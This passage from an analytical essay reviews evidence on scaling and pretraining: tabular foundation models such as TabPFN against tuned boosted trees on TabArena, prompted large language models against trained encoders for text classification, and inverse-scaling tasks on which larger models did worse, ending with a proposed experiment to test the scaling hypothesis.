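Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. They rescaled it so that the best method on each dataset scored 1 and the worst 0. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest of the boosted trees. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed methods tuned for four hours. With half the training rows, it did as well as the next best method with all of them, so it needed fewer examples, as the reply predicts. It also did best on the benchmark that Grinsztajn and colleagues built.

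However, a ranking measure can't detect overconfidence. On the x problem, any output that rises with x gets the best possible score, 5/6, even if its probabilities are far too extreme.

Several rival models followed. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) write in *TabICLv2* that pretrained models have "dethroned" boosted trees, and they credit their own model's performance partly to a generator designed to produce varied synthetic data. One of them, Varoquaux, co-wrote the 2022 paper on why trees outperform deep learning with Grinsztajn, who now helps develop TabPFN.

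Researchers track the competition on TabArena, a continually updated benchmark. Its first edition, *TabArena* (2025), selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and found that pretrained models were strong mainly on small datasets. The table gives more recent Elo scores from Prior Labs. A lead of 400 points means a method should win about 91% of comparisons.

| Method | Type | Elo, 36 datasets with 500–10,000 rows | Elo, 15 datasets with 10,000–100,000 rows | Training seconds per 1,000 rows, all datasets |
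|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | Pretrained, extra compute per answer | 1824 | 2494 | 2.0 |
| TabFM+ | Pretrained | 1806 | 2003 | 9.2 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1796 | 2293 | 1.8 |
| EXAONE-Tabular | Pretrained | 1708 | 1995 | 1.9 |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 1553 | 1689 | 0.7 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Network trained on each dataset | 1455 | 1608 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Boosted trees | 1372 | 1572 | 417 |
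| CatBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1349 | 1600 | 1,346 |

On the smaller datasets, the uncertainty ranges of the leading models overlap, so their order is unsettled, but all of the pretrained models here beat the tuned trees. Their lead looks much bigger on the larger datasets, partly because Elo counts wins and ignores their margin, and a large test set lets a slightly better model win more consistently. TabArena also measures how much error a user could remove by switching to the best method for each dataset. By that measure, TabPFN-3.5 is about 9 percentage points better than CatBoost on both the smaller and the larger datasets.

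First place is also in dispute. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported in November that Amazon's model of the same name led all single models on TabArena. Prior Labs had published its tables in September, too early to include it.

There is also a conflict of interest. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark called BeyondArena, discloses that some of TabArena's maintainers work at Prior Labs. Results elsewhere are more mixed. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Pretrained models were the strongest family, but trees and tuned networks remained competitive and often won when computing time was limited. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* states its finding in its title, which suggests that pretraining may bring no gain for some medical uses.

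### Where pretraining on tables stops helping

The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows, the 2025 version up to 10,000, and TabPFN-3.5 handles up to a million rows and 6,000 features. But a model that accepts a large table may not predict well on it. *Beyond IID* compared three pretrained models with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. A pretrained model was clearly best on half of the datasets and matched the best conventional method on another 20%. Only two of the dataset properties tested hurt the pretrained models to a statistically significant degree: having more than 100,000 training rows, and having a test set drawn from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

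The first does not count against the reply, because a prior matters most when data is scarce, and a method that learns from scratch can catch up once it has enough rows. The second is more serious, because learned shortcuts fail when a model makes predictions for a new hospital. Pretraining on varied synthetic tables did not protect these models from that failure.

Prior Labs responded by adding invented datasets in which the test rows come from a new group. It reports that TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods on grouped data with up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned networks still lead when larger tables are included. On some of these datasets, Prior Labs departed from the benchmark's procedure by letting TabPFN see which group each row belonged to. The improvement gives the reply some support, but the developers got it by anticipating a particular kind of problem.

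It is harder to say how much of the progress came from scale, but the results so far suggest that the variety of the training tasks matters more than the size of the model. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as TabPFN-3, and leads it by 235 Elo points, but Prior Labs also changed the column encoding and the synthetic training datasets. The 2025 version of TabPFN beat the original with about a quarter of the parameters. Mitra-v2, with 77 million parameters, performs about as well on TabArena as TabFM, which has 1.6 billion. Mitra-v2's developers credit a larger and more varied set of synthetic training tasks.

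### Labelling texts

A large language model, the most familiar product of broad pretraining, can sort news stories by topic from a prompt that describes the topics, with no training examples. The usual alternative is to take an encoder, a much smaller network also pretrained on a lot of text, and train it further on labelled stories. Since both are pretrained, comparing them means comparing more pretraining with more examples of the task.

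In the study of text classification costs discussed earlier, small trained models beat prompted large ones on AG News and were much cheaper on DBpedia. But AG News has 120,000 labelled training stories and DBpedia has 560,000 labelled entries, far more than most people with a classification task could collect.

Labels also convey conventions that a prompt may leave out. AG News has separate categories for business and for science and technology, and a story about a software company's profits could go in either. A trained encoder can learn from the labels which category the original labellers preferred, but a prompted model can't work this out from general knowledge if the prompt omits it. This may explain some of the encoder's advantage.

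Broader pretraining should help more when labels are few and the task depends on reading comprehension. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, Ivgi and colleagues' small transformers improved little with thousands of labels or with increased model size, which suggests that such a task requires knowledge or skill from broader pretraining.

Whether it is cheaper to train an encoder or prompt a large model depends mostly on the number of texts. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 labels at 10 cents each are enough to train an encoder that then costs almost nothing to run, while prompting a large model costs 0.2 cents per text. The labels cost $200, so the encoder becomes cheaper after 100,000 texts. The user of a prompted model also needs some labels to check its accuracy. With 200 labelled texts, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

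| Situation | Likely better choice |
|---|---|
| Few labels, categories easy to describe | Prompted large model |
| Few labels, answers require careful reading | Prompted large model |
| Thousands of labels, categories follow a local convention | Trained encoder |
| Very many texts to label | Trained encoder, if it is accurate enough |

A user can also combine the two by having a large language model turn each text into numbers for a smaller classifier. *Beyond IID* tested this on tables with text columns, comparing an encoder with 8 billion parameters to TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. The encoder did better in 78% of comparisons on short texts but in only 6% on longer ones. The team had reduced each text to just 32 numbers, which probably lowered the encoder's performance more on long texts, so the result may not apply to other set-ups.

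The kind of data a model is pretrained on can matter more than the amount. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, forecast changes in companies' earnings for the following year. TabFM, pretrained on synthetic tables, was more accurate than a language model fine-tuned for the task and used less compute. This is only one numerical task, but the result counts against the idea that pretraining on broad text is best for every task.

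### Simple tasks on which larger language models did worse

Language models had already had their broad pretraining when researchers found simple tasks on which the larger ones did worse. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describes a public contest with cash prizes for such tasks, which produced 11 datasets. The analysis identifies four likely causes:

- The model repeats a text it has memorised when the instructions ask for something else, for instance by completing a proverb in the usual way when told to change the ending.
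- It imitates an undesirable pattern in its training text.
- The task contains an easier task that distracts from the real one.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes hindsight neglect, a task with only two possible answers that illustrates the last cause. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the final question breaks this pattern. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and wins. The bet loses $85 on average, so the right answer is no. But "did the bettor win?" fits the examples as well as the intended rule does, so a model that is better at picking up patterns from its prompt may be more easily misled.

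*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell with model size and then rose again in still larger models. One possible reason is that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one. On the mismatched bets, they would guess and score about 50%. A medium-sized model that looks only at the outcome would score 0%, and a large one that works out the odds would score 100%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on hindsight neglect.

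Adding one worked example to the prompt made all 11 curves U-shaped or flat. Asking for intermediate reasoning as well made many of the U-shaped curves rise steadily. However, a person had to write the examples and reasoning steps for each task, so part of the improvement came from someone who already knew what made the task misleading.

Newer models still have this problem. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 questions from standard benchmarks on which larger models did worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of the questions in each benchmark. On these, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. Searching a benchmark for questions that favour small models will turn up some by chance and exaggerate the difference on those questions. But chance is unlikely to explain all of them,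 because the pattern appeared in four families of models. Limiting the length of answers reversed the ranking, which suggests that the larger models were able to answer these questions but went wrong in long responses.

Extra reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as a model uses more compute to answer.

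### What would count against the reply

The evidence from tabular data supports the defender on the main point. Pretraining on many tasks has produced networks that learn from small datasets better than tuned trees do, in the way Gwern described. But a bigger network is still not always better. Inverse scaling occurred in broadly pretrained models, and on the x problem pretraining could reduce the number of examples needed but not raise the 75% limit.

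The defender also has to say in advance how much variety in the pretraining tasks is enough. If every failure can be blamed on pretraining tasks that were too narrow, and every decline can be expected to reverse at some larger size, then no result on a small task could count against the hypothesis. Prior Labs' work on grouped data shows how easily this can happen. When a model does poorly on one kind of task, the developers add similar tasks to its pretraining, and the weakness shrinks. That is good engineering, but testing the hypothesis requires tasks that the developers did not prepare for.

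The x problem would make a useful test because its floors are known exactly. An experimenter could fix the network design and the generator of invented tables, then vary only the number of parameters and the number and variety of pretraining datasets. The generator should include noisy tasks but leave out the x problem. Each pretrained network would then receive fresh samples of 10, 30 and 100 points from the x problem. At the classical rate, a two-parameter method has an excess loss of very roughly 0.1 nats with 10 points and 0.01 with 100, so a good prior could still reduce the loss at these sample sizes.

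If this reply is right, the excess loss at each sample size will fall as pretraining grows, until it is close to that of an exact Bayesian calculation with the same prior. If the excess loss leveled off well above that, or if larger networks did worse after equally thorough pretraining and tuning, a defender of the scaling hypothesis could no longer blame the small dataset.
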